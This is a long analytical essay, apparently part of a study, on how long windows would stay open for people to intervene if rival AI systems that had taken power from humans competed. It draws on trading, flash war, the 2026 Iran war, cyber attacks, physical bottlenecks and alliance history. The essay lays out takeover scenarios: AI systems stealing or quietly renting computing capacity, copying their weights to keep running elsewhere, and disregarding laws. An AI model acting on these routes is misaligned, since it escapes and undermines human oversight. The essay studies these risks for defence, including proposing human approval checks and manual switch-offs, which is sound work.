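People can profit from openings that last 7 milliseconds because they own the trading machines, set their limits and can switch them off. During the Flash Crash, trading systems paused at preset thresholds until staff decided what to do. AI systems that had taken power from people would have no such thresholds unless someone had managed to keep them in place. There might also be no one like the exchange officials, who had a complete record of the trading and the authority to cancel some of the trades.

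Market openings are short partly because every firm in a latency race sees the same prices at nearly the same time, so they all try to trade on a stale quote at once. Rival AI systems, by contrast, would hide their weaknesses where they could. If only one competitor knew that a rival's data centre had failed, it might have days to exploit the failure because nobody else would be racing to do so. People would benefit from the extra time only if they also knew about the failure.

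Stale quotes are much alike and turn up about a thousand times a day in a single pair of securities, so firms can study them, build a machine to exploit them and test it on thousands of examples. A break between two AI powers might happen once, in a form neither had met before. The two would have to work out what had happened, what to offer and whether to believe the answer. Johnson and colleagues point out that programs acting in under a second have to be relatively simple and use little memory. Harder decisions would take longer, though AI systems might still make them in minutes where a government needs weeks.

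Some of the speed comes from rules that people wrote. Budish and colleagues blame the design of exchanges, which trade continuously and process messages one by one, and they argue that auctions held about once a second would remove most of the value of being slightly faster. Market openings are also short because a single message can close them, whereas taking over a port or a power station involves physical steps. The market figures therefore apply best to contests in which a move consists entirely of sending data, as attacks on computer networks often do.

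## How fast war and cyber attack move when machines fight

War combines moves that consist only of data with moves that need aircraft, ships and soldiers. Software can now pick out a target in seconds, but a bomber still needs hours to reach it. In a war between AI systems, how long an opening lasted would depend on which of these moves were needed to close it.

### Flash war

A *flash war* is an escalation in which automated systems react to one another too quickly for the people in charge to stop them. The name comes from the flash crash. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned of flash wars in his 2018 Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second*. He expanded on the argument in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

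Scharre argues that a force that reacts faster can strike before its opponent does, so every military feels pressure to let machines decide, even if it would rather not. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre thinks armies could end up like trading firms, which had to match their competitors' speed.

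Scharre also argues that an army can test its own systems but can't know what the enemy will do or how the two sides' machines will affect each other. Two systems that each behave sensibly in tests might provoke one another in the field. Soldiers can follow a vague order to defend themselves without starting a war, but he isn't confident that machines would understand the consequences in the same way.

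If the machines provoked one another, the conflict could escalate before anyone intervened. Scharre compares the commanders to coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but not the individual moves. The Chicago exchange halted trading during the Flash Crash, but no authority has the power to suspend fighting between two armies.

Escalation is the weakest step, because it requires commanders to have given machines both the weapons and the authority to widen a fight. A program authorized only to shoot down incoming missiles can waste its interceptors or hit a friendly aircraft, but it can't bomb a capital. Scharre thinks large-scale fighting too fast for human control may be several decades away. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which draws the same parallel with the Flash Crash, is more hopeful about halts and suggests that the circuit breakers on individual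 shares could be a model for military AI. An army could build such limits into its own systems, but it would then have to trust its rival not to attack during the pause.

Some evidence suggests that AI models escalate readily when given the chance. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, describes a 2026 study of 21 simulated nuclear crises involving three leading AI models. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 crises (95 percent), and strategic nuclear threats featured in 76 percent. The figures don't measure how fast the models acted. Without results for people in the same crises, they also can't show that machines escalate more readily than human leaders. And the models were not commanding automated forces that react to each other within seconds, the situation Scharre fears.

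In May 2025, according to the same website, seven automated Russian V2U attack drones left their planned mission, formed a holding pattern and coordinated attacks on vehicles and civilians. If the report is accurate, it supports Scharre's point about unpredictable behaviour. But the drones were all on one side, so the incident isn't an example of two forces driving each other on.

### Machines that already fire by themselves

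The longest record of machines deciding when to fire comes from air and missile defence. A missile that appears 18 kilometres from a warship, flying at 300 metres a second, will arrive in one minute, and others may be coming from different directions. The crew can switch the ship's defences to an automatic mode that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming threats without human approval.

Scharre says countries have had such systems since at least the 1980s but have not widely used the automatic modes in conflicts. There is therefore little record of their mistakes, though in a couple of incidents in 2003 the American Patriot system fired on its own side. People still make a decision, but they make it earlier, when they choose the mode and the rules, and the machine applies it to events they haven't yet seen.

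A flash war can start only if at least one side lets its machines attack, because purely defensive systems don't fire until something is coming at them. This kind of automatic exchange ends within minutes, once the defences have stopped everything or something has got through, and it usually leaves the larger dispute unchanged.

### Four time scales

Arguments about the speed of war often confuse four time scales. An *engagement* is a single exchange of fire and may last seconds or minutes. A *battle* is many engagements over the same ground or objective and usually takes hours or days. A *campaign* is a series of battles or strikes with a larger aim and takes weeks or months. The *war* lasts until the parties settle or one of them can't continue, which may take years.

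Vision of Humanity writes of military campaigns run at machine speed, though its evidence, 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours of a war, covers only the first day of a campaign. Scharre asks how anyone would end a war that happens at superhuman speed, but his two main examples, missile defence and share trading, are closer to engagements than to wars.

The distinction matters for openings because a third party can rarely gain anything within an engagement. It doesn't have time to make an offer, and the fighters want nothing that it could deliver in a minute. In a battle, a third party that already controls a nearby port or a stock of spare parts might be able to bargain. In a campaign or a war, the fighters need fuel, repairs, passage through other people's territory, allies and sometimes a mediator. People could plausibly still provide these in a world of rival AI systems, so openings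 should appear mostly in campaigns and wars.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the US military used AI more in the war that followed than in any earlier one, so it is probably the best test so far of how AI affects the pace of a large conflict.

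The campaign opened with 900 strikes in 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds. Defense One (2026), drawing on military fact sheets, put the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets. The pace then fell to an average of roughly 460 targets a day over the first 13 days, based on the total of about 6,000 in the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command that ran the campaign. A later CENTCOM fact sheet gave a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April, which implies around 280 a day since the earlier count. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), estimated 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled after three weeks.

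Preparation explains at least part of the first day's pace. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the strikes followed months and in some cases years of planning against these targets, as IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reported. A long list of targets studied in peacetime lets a force move very quickly once, but the force has to find new targets as the list runs out.

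The main AI tool was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intelligence and troop movements and recommends targets. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets before the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI had cut some processes from hours, and sometimes days, to seconds.

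Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, swore in a court statement that Maven had enabled US forces to fire at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that Stanley credited a version of xAI's Grok model with greatly increasing efficiency. He made the statement to defend the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, so he had reason to emphasize AI's contribution. None of these figures measures how the campaign would have differed without AI.

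Cutting one step of a strike to seconds may speed up the whole process far less than it speeds up that step. Suppose planners take six hours to find and confirm a target, one hour to approve the strike and five hours to arm an aircraft and fly it there. If software does the first step in ten seconds, that step is more than 2,000 times faster, but the whole process takes about six hours instead of twelve. Software that prepares many strikes at once can more than double the number of strikes per day, until aircraft, crews or munitions run short.

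People have kept the approval step. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators that humans make the decisions and AI does not make lethal ones. On 16 September, five witnesses discussed whether such assurances are enough at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognize a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

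The hearing dealt with military AI in general, and the witnesses had no inside account of how the Pentagon approved its targets in Iran. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked to what extent, if at all, the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He added that AI can help with this, for instance by detecting changes in satellite images.

On the first day, an American-made Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. UN and Iranian officials said it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under the age of 12. The building had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but satellite images show that a wall was built between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators' preliminary view was that US forces had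 made a targeting mistake. By mid-September the Pentagon hadn't published its findings or said whether AI had proposed the target. Whether a person or an AI made the mistake, a careful check could have caught it, because the wall had stood for about a decade.

### What the speed did not settle

Nine months later the war was still undecided. Iran was still striking US forces in the region and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

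The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The state kept functioning, even though this was about as severe a blow to its leadership as an enemy could hope for. The Revolutionary Guard fired back the same day and claimed full control of the Strait of Hormuz on 3 March. On 8 March Iran announced that Khamenei's son would succeed him, according to *Timeline* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Anyone trying to exploit the vacancy would have had eight days to do so, against an opponent that was still fighting.

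Other openings lasted longer. On 21 March President Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the strait or face attacks on its energy infrastructure, then postponed the attacks by five days and again by ten. Pakistan passed on an American peace plan that became public on 24 March, Iran replied on 6 April, and a two-week ceasefire followed on 8 April. Trump and Iran's president signed a 14-point deal on 17 June, but Trump declared it over on 8 July, as NDTV's *If US Makes Another Mistake* recounts. On 31 October Trump told the Saudi crown prince that he planned to attack after the US midterm elections, and the prince pleaded with him to wait. In mid-November Trump was reportedly still considering whether to hold off. Qatar was still trying to bring the two sides' proposals closer that month, according to The Korea Times' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable*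 (2026).

Governments with diplomats ready could act within openings like these. The war contained thousands of strikes, each over in moments, and a handful of openings for outsiders that lasted days or weeks. In the earlier arithmetic, these longer openings gave slow institutions most of their chance to act. One war can't show how common such openings are, or whether wars between AI systems would have any.

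Much of the delay also came from people. Trump chose to postpone attacks, and he consulted allies by telephone over several weeks. Iran took nearly two weeks to answer the peace plan. Two AI systems might exchange the same proposal and reply in minutes. Other parts of the war, such as moving an aircraft carrier into the region or reopening a blocked strait, would have taken just as long with machines in charge. The Iranian case is therefore good evidence that fast targeting doesn't make a war short, but weaker evidence that a war would stay long if machines also did the negotiating.

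### From a software flaw to an attack

Attacks on computer networks have fewer physical steps than combat, so their pace should be closer to that of financial trading than to that of a military encounter in the Strait of Hormuz. One measure of their speed is the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. Users learn from the disclosure that they should install a correction, called a patch, but attackers also learn where to look.

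The Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by a group of cybersecurity researchers, follows the average length of this interval. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the average fell to one year in about 2021, to one month in 2025, and below both one week and one day in 2026. The tracker projected that it would fall to one hour by the end of 2026 and to one minute by 2028.

If these figures are right, the interval shrank by a factor of about 365 in five years. The average includes only flaws that somebody was seen to exploit, and attackers ignore many flaws. If the tracker groups flaws by year of disclosure, its latest averages are also too low, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 that attackers first use in 2027 isn't yet counted. Neither problem is likely to explain a fall this large, but both are reasons for caution about the most recent milestones. The projections also assume that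 the trend will continue down to times that allow little more than an automatic response.

The interval measures how quickly attackers respond, not how long a flaw stays usable. A flaw stays usable on a particular computer until its owner installs the patch. If the owner takes 30 days, attackers who need 31 days to develop an attack get nothing, while attackers who need one day have 29 days to use it. The faster attackers gain more because the owner still takes 30 days to patch.

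The Cipher Brief article says defenders had planned on having months to patch. AI tools have started to write patches, but a person usually reviews them before they are applied. The article uses a common military description of decision-making, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. It argues that AI can shrink the first two steps almost to nothing, but that the whole cycle still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. It concludes that in some cyber operations human review ensures defeat. The article argues for more automation, but its reasoning holds wherever human review is the slowest step. If rival AI systems dropped that review and patched within minutes of a disclosure, flaws in either system would stay open only briefly, and people would have little chance to use them.

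Longer cyber contests have moved at the speed of the people behind them. In an excerpt from his 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez, Scharre gives the example of Conficker, a self-spreading program that infected computers across the internet. New versions kept appearing, and a task force of police, intelligence agencies and companies fought each in turn. The program copied itself at machine speed, but people designed every new version. Such a campaign would go faster if the program could adapt by itself, which Scharre treats as an open question. The Cipher Brief article, citing Anthropic's own description, says the company's Mythos model can find and use unknown flaws with minimal or no human input, which removes some of the human delay.

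### Fast weapons and long wars

The evidence from Iran supports a more general reply to the fear of flash war, which is that faster decisions help only when deciding, rather than the weapon's travel, is the slow part. Deciding is the slow part in cyber attack, short-range fighting and perhaps the use of laser weapons. When a weapon takes hours to arrive, a defender gains little by answering within a second, and can use the time to find out whether the alarm is false. Even a nuclear attack by long-range missile leaves the defender some minutes.

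Ukraine is another case in which speed has failed to produce a quick result. Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the war has gone on for more than four years although drones now find and hit targets in minutes. Scharre says drones seem to be making the front lines more static, though he adds that the front is static for many reasons. Each side can see the other gathering troops for an assault and prepare, so neither can easily concentrate enough force to break through. If he is right, faster engagements have helped slow the campaign, and a higher tempo can go along with longer openings.

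A short exchange between machines can still set off a long war. A program exploring a rival's network might enter part of its nuclear warning system by accident, and the rival might mistake this for preparation for a first strike. An exchange lasting seconds could then have consequences for years. People might have many chances to intervene during the war, but they would already be living through it. The war with Iran also began with a day of very fast strikes, but machines didn't start it, because political leaders chose to launch the strikes after long planning.

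A short exchange might also settle a war. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that after 2030 AI will run the decisive early engagements and that any military keeping people in the loop, or even in a supervisory role, will lose. He assumes that AI will by then match people at every cognitive task and improve itself without their help. He cites estimates that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding Claude made it ten times faster again, which would be fifty times in all. The US military used that system most heavily in a war that had an overwhelming first day but no decisive result. Lacey could fairly answer that people were still in charge on both sides, and that two forces run by machines would behave differently.

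Wars between AI systems might end quickly. In the theory of war that Goldstein applies to AI, one cause of war is disagreement over who would win. Scharre notes that military strength is becoming harder to judge as more of it consists of software. Tanks are easy to count, but two armies may have to fight to learn whose drone software is better. A brief exchange between AI systems could show which is stronger, and the weaker one, with no population or voters to persuade, might concede at once. Human states rarely give up so easily. In an interview, Scharre says the ugly reality is likely that people must suffer and die before a war can end politically.

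Even after a quick surrender, securing the settlement would take longer. People could still have a chance to intervene while the loser handed over its data centres, power stations and weapons.

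## What factories, energy and distance do to the pace

The strongest objection to premise 2 is based on physical delays. AI systems may think much faster than people, but they will compete for chips, electricity and territory, and faster thinking doesn't make concrete set sooner or ships sail faster. An AI system might concede defeat in seconds and still need weeks to hand over its power stations. If rivals have to wait for physical steps, the openings between them might last for months.

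How much the objection is worth depends on the contest. Suppose a full cycle of move and countermove takes time T. A share p of it goes to physical steps and the rest to deliberation, which here covers everything that faster thinking can speed up, such as analysis, planning, bargaining and writing software. If deliberation becomes k times faster, the new cycle takes

T × (p + (1 − p)/k).

If deliberation becomes 50 times faster, a 12-month cycle shrinks to about 8.5 months when 70 percent of it is physical, and to about 25 days when only 5 percent is.

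| Physical share of a 12-month cycle | Deliberation 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.8 months | 8.5 months | 8.4 months |
| 30% | 4.4 months | 3.8 months | 3.7 months |
| 5% | 53 days | 25 days | 22 days |

The cycle can never be shorter than T × p, its original length times the share of it that is physical. When 70 percent of a one-year cycle is physical, thinking a hundred times faster instead of ten times saves only about ten more days, so an error about the speed of AI matters much less than an error about p. The original length matters too. With a physical share of 5 percent and thinking sped up 50 times (k = 50), a one-day cycle would shrink to about 100 minutes.

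An opening can be shorter than a full cycle. If a better offer can end it, as in the freight example, only the time spent deliberating matters, even when the competition is over steel mills.

### How long the physical steps take

Chip plants take years to build. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, who heads the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new chip technology, build the capacity and bring it to full production. Adding capacity for an existing technology takes less time. In April, SemiWiki quoted Wei as saying that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Focus Taiwan reported that he was responding to a question about Elon Musk's plan to make his own chips. As the market leader, TSMC has an interest in telling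 newcomers that there are no shortcuts.

Past chip plants were built somewhat faster. According to the research firm TrendForce, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020 and found that they took an average of 682 days to go from groundbreaking to production, with averages of 584 days in Japan and 736 in the United States. These figures don't refute Wei's, because older plants were simpler and production starts well before a plant reaches full output.

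Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* cites the engineering company Exyte's estimates that building a fab takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Exyte blames slow American permits and American crews not working around the clock. So about half of the American time has little to do with physical limits. An AI system that ignored permits and ran robots all night would avoid much of that delay, so p would be lower for that system than the construction schedule suggests.

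Even in a finished plant, an advanced chip usually takes three months or more to make. AI processors then go through advanced packaging, which joins them to memory in a single unit. Wei said a shortage of packaging capacity at TSMC was limiting his customers' growth.

The chips also need electricity. Before a large data centre can draw power from the grid, it needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) puts the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear. A builder can order both at once, so the wait for both is about two and a half years. It may be longer for the largest transformers, and pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts who estimate up to four years.

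Most of this wait is probably time spent in a queue. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average lead time for transformers at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Demand grew over those years, while transformers did not become more than twice as hard to build. Power Magazine reports that demand for the type that connects power stations to the grid had risen 274 percent since 2019. A buyer who could outbid everyone else, or seize the factory, might therefore get a transformer in 50 weeks or less. Distance adds comparatively little time, since a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots takes about 17 days to cover 6,000 nautical miles, roughly the distance from Taiwan to California.

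Drones are much quicker to produce. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that a new robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, six to nine at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Drone makers can start without a new factory. During the war in Ukraine, production of small piloted attack drones began in artisan workshops and grew to more than two million a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that output of all kinds of drones was about 16 million in 2025. They think it could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so factories run by AI could well grow faster.

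Drone warfare also changes faster than drone factories do. In Ukraine, one side fits its drones with a new radio or steering method, the other changes its jamming, and the first has to adapt again, often within weeks or a few months. If a cycle takes eight weeks, two of them spent making and fitting parts, then deliberating 50 times faster would shorten it to about 15 days. If the countermeasure were only a software update, p would be close to zero and the cycle would take about a day.

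### Whether intelligence can shorten the physical steps

All these durations come from industries that people run. If AI also makes the physical steps m times faster, the formula becomes

T × (p/m + (1 − p)/k).

For the 12-month cycle with a physical share of 70 percent and k at 50, doubling the speed of the physical steps cuts the cycle from 8.5 months to about 4.3. Making those steps ten times faster cuts it to about 28 days. Much of the published disagreement about bottlenecks amounts to disagreement about m, although none of the writers uses that symbol.

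In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the spread of those products through the economy, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. For example, electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up clearly in productivity, because owners gained little until they had redesigned their factories around production lines and reorganized the work.

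They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero took a few hours and the cars have taken over two decades, because safety limited how much each round of road testing could expand on the last. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that making the AI better at improving itself would not remove such limits, because the bottlenecks lie outside the technology.

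Much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from people. Workers have to learn new habits, managers have to reorganize and regulators have to be satisfied. AI systems that already ran a country's factories would have fewer of these delays. The driving example applies better to such systems, since any system that acts in the physical world has to learn from mistakes that set it back, though a hostile system might not treat injuries to people as a setback. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the scenario itself, because they expect people and organizations to stay in control, in which case nobody would need to recover influence from rival AI systems.

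In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and exists in millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. Extra intelligence adds little where something else is scarce, just as extra pilots add little to an air force that is short of planes.

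Amodei lists what those other factors might be. Cells grow, machines run and people reply at their own speed. Some fields lack data, and some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments cause delays, and the laws of physics set absolute limits. He expects these factors to restrict AI heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells in a dish. In the formula, m would start near 1 and rise, though he doesn't say how quickly.

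Some delays that seem physical may come from a shortage of ideas. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but Amodei points out that they took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. No experiment had to run that long. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant doubted that anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes could not be avoided.

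How much laws and customs slow an AI also depends on whether it shares human values. Amodei notes that a system that does would not want to break laws or harm people to get results faster. Misaligned systems fighting each other for power might be willing to do either, so laws and customs would constrain them less than they constrain the AI in his essay.

Forethought, a research group, makes the case for the fastest change. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that AI would first direct human workers, then run factories in which robots build more robots. They think such factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. A third phase would use manufacturing that places individual atoms. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for an industrial economy that doubles every week and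 the limits on natural resources that might prevent it.

Even on these assumptions the acceleration takes years. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and each speed-up needs only one doubling, the next doubling takes half a year, the one after that a quarter, and the robots are doubling weekly after about two years. If each speed-up needs five doublings, reaching that rate takes about ten years. One reader suggested that a superintelligent system might need fewer doublings. Another thought that if solar panels power the factories, the shortest possible doubling time is longer than Davidson and Hadshar had estimated, because the panels must first collect the energy needed to build a copy.

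The three positions are therefore close on heavy industry for the first year or two of a contest, when physical steps would still take months under all three. They differ greatly about the years after that, so openings that depend on construction would probably be longest early on.

### Which contests have few physical steps

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a large file of numbers produced by training. Copying a five-terabyte file over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over an hour. A system that loses a building can therefore continue elsewhere almost at once, provided it has chips to run on. p is also close to zero for financial trades and attacks on computer networks.

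Persuasion has few physical steps, but it still takes time. An AI system can write a million messages in the time a person takes to read one, but then it has to wait for people to read them, talk to each other and change their minds. Amodei counts communication with people among the things that run at a fixed speed. Turning a whole electorate might take months, though a phone call might be enough to win over the one official who can reopen a port.

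Competition for territory, energy and chips is slow. An army has to move to occupy ground, and new generating capacity can't come online until its transformers arrive. Raising output of advanced chips beyond the capacity of existing plants takes years, at least until robots build plants much faster than people do.

Most real contests mix these kinds, and the quickest method that works determines how long they last. Suppose two AI systems both need the output of one power station. The loser could build another in three years or break into the first station's control software in a day. The contest could then last only about a day, even though the prize is physical. A long lead time protects people only if nobody can get the same thing by sending data.

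Physical steps also slow people down. In the freight example, the ministry's engineers needed three days to get into the control rooms, and no decision by the minister could have shortened the drive by much. A slow contest helps people only when the machines' physical steps take longer than the people's. People who already run the power station, or live next to it, have an advantage regardless of how fast they think.

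### A leader that loses a third of its computing capacity

How long a weakened leader stays weak depends heavily on how many physical steps its recovery takes. Suppose the strongest AI system owns 100 units of computing capacity and its nearest rival owns 80. A fire destroys 33 of the leader's units, which leaves it with 67. It needs a little more than 13 units to overtake its rival again and 33 to get back to where it was. (All these figures are invented.)

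If the leader can only rebuild, its recovery time depends on what it lost. It might recover in about half a year if the building and its grid connection survive and it can take the whole output of an existing chip plant. If it has to replace large transformers at ordinary lead times, it needs about two and a half years. If physical work takes up 90 percent of that time, thinking 50 times faster saves only about three months. A system that needs a new chip plant would be weak for three to five years on Wei's figures, unless it can build much faster than TSMC.

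Recovery also depends on what the rival does in the meantime. If both systems double their capacity every year, the former leader is back at 100 units after seven months, but it is still behind because the rival has grown to 120. People who wanted to play the two against each other would have much longer than seven months to do so.

If the leader can rent machines, the wait could shrink to hours. It would have to find owners with spare machines, agree on a price and copy its weights across. Cloud computing companies already rent out machines automatically, so the leader might have much of its capacity back before any person learned who the customer was. But spare capacity might be scarce. If everyone else owns 200 units and 5 percent of them are idle, the leader finds only 10, which is not quite enough to overtake its rival. It would have to outbid existing users for more, and the rival would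 have a reason to bid against it. TSMC described the current gap between demand and supply for its chips as very large and expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, which suggests that owners of computing capacity would be in a strong bargaining position if such a contest happened soon.

Human owners could use that position to ask for something better than money, such as control of the leader's remaining power supply. They would have to know that the leader was the customer and bargain jointly, like the ten countries with equally good ports. An owner who lets software accept every paying customer cannot do this, because the deal is done before anyone considers it.

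Theft might be quicker still. A leader that had already broken into other people's data centres could start using their machines within minutes, while one that still had to break in might need days. Stolen machines in many different places could run more copies of the system, but training a new model usually needs chips with very fast connections between them. Theft would also give people a second chance, because owners who discovered it could switch their machines off at a time they chose, leaving the leader weak again until it found replacements. If the leader did not know that they had noticed, people might have weeks to prepare for that period.

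In all three cases, a rival could act before people do. If it can break into the leader's remaining systems while they are overloaded, it might take them over on the first afternoon, leaving people to face one stronger system instead of two weaker ones. The fire would be hard to hide, since grid operators see a large drop in demand within seconds.

The leader stays weak for as long as its fastest remaining way to recover takes. The years it would need to rebuild therefore help people only if it can't rent or steal chips instead. Chip owners can make both harder before any damage occurs. They could require a person to approve any very large rental and make sure their staff can disconnect the machines by hand. If AI systems already own nearly all the chips, human owners have little left to withhold or switch off, and how long the leader stays weak depends mainly on its rivals.

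## How long splits between rival powers stayed open in history

Governments have tried for centuries to exploit splits between stronger powers, and historians can date many of those splits. The dates show how long splits last when both sides deliberate at human speed and how much of that time outsiders use before they act, but not how long a split between AI systems would last.

### Wedge strategies

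A *wedge strategy* is a state's attempt to split a rival alliance or keep it from forming. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011), the political scientist Timothy Crawford argued that the attempts most likely to matter use selective accommodation, offering concessions or rewards to one opponent but not another. A defender can use it to keep a lesser enemy from joining a greater one, and an expansionist can use it to isolate its next victim.

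Crawford spoke in 2022 at a seminar at CNA, an American non-profit that studies security. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) summarizes the questions he thinks a power should answer before trying to divide its opponents. It has to decide which opponent is its main adversary and which is the target it wants to move. It should ask how much harder the adversary would be to influence if the target and the adversary grew closer. It also needs reward power, the ability to offer more than the adversary of whatever the target cares about most. Ideally it can deliver the reward within a reasonable time and without anyone else's consent. Crawford suggests considering modest goals, since making a target neutral is sometimes more rewarding than trying to recruit it. The power's own allies may also object to the plan.

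People facing rival AI systems would probably find the question about reward power the hardest. They would need to have something a system wants more than anything its rival can offer, and in most countries an official would need many other people to agree before handing over a power station.

In *The Power to Divide* (2022), Crawford examined eight episodes of diplomacy around the two world wars. He concluded that states trying to divide their adversaries do best when they credibly accommodate their enemies' allies or likely allies. Izumikawa disputes the related claim that pressure only drives enemies closer together, because enough historical cases contradict it. In his theory, states usually prefer rewards but turn to pressure when they see a grave threat.

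Recent attempts to split alliances have mostly failed, even when made by large states with professional diplomats. Analysts at CNA studied six cases between 2013 and 2021 in which Russia or China tried to pull an American ally away. They found one clear success, in which Russia used arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. Pressure sometimes backfired, as when Australia moved closer to the United States.

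### How long alliances last

Formal alliances give a much larger sample. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) covers 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. A member broke the terms of 105, and the partners replaced 75 with alliances that carried different obligations. Another 47 ran to their scheduled end, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The remaining 44 were still in force at the end of 2001 or had continued under a new treaty with the same obligations.

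Leeds and Savun give alliances an average life of 9.3 years, although the averages they report for the four kinds of ending combine to about 10.6. The political scientist Scott Wolford puts the average at about eleven years in *American Alliances and the Long Peace* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs) and notes that America's main alliances have lasted for decades.

If violations and renegotiations both count as early endings, 180 alliances ended early in 186 years, or about one a year. Most of these endings were of no use to any given outside state. Denmark, for example, would have gained little from the end of an alliance between two South American states.

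Leeds and Savun also estimated what makes an alliance more likely to end early. The risk was 88 percent higher if either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10 percent since the signing, and 53 percent higher if either member's political institutions had changed markedly. A large fall in the threat from outside raised the risk by 62 percent, though that result depended on where they set the threshold. A new alliance with an outside state was associated with a 226 percent higher risk, but they think this figure is probably misleading, because some states look for a new partner when they already want to leave the old one.

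If AI systems responded to the same pressures, their alliances would break often. A state's share of world power normally takes years to change by 10 percent, but a fire that destroyed a third of an AI system's chips would cut its share by more than that in an afternoon. Frequent breaks would create more openings, though probably shorter ones. Leeds and Savun found that members were less likely to break an alliance that also committed them to cooperate on non-military matters, so AI systems with many shared interests might stay allied longer.

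*Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration, 1816-1984*, by Scott Bennett, reports that among 207 alliances, the longer an alliance had lasted, the more likely it was to dissolve. If agreements between AI systems followed the same pattern, a settlement that ended one split would become more likely to break down the longer it lasted, starting another split. The new split would help only people who still had something to bargain with.

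Treaty dates are a crude guide to real relations, however. Leeds and Savun rely mainly on what governments declare, so they count the defence pact between Kenya and Ethiopia as unbroken. Kenya took no active part in Ethiopia's war with Somalia in 1977 and 1978, but the two governments reaffirmed the pact afterwards. The treaty of alliance between the Soviet Union and China ran until 1980, eleven years after their soldiers fought each other on the border. One has to look at individual cases to find out how long a split stayed open.

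### Five splits and their dates

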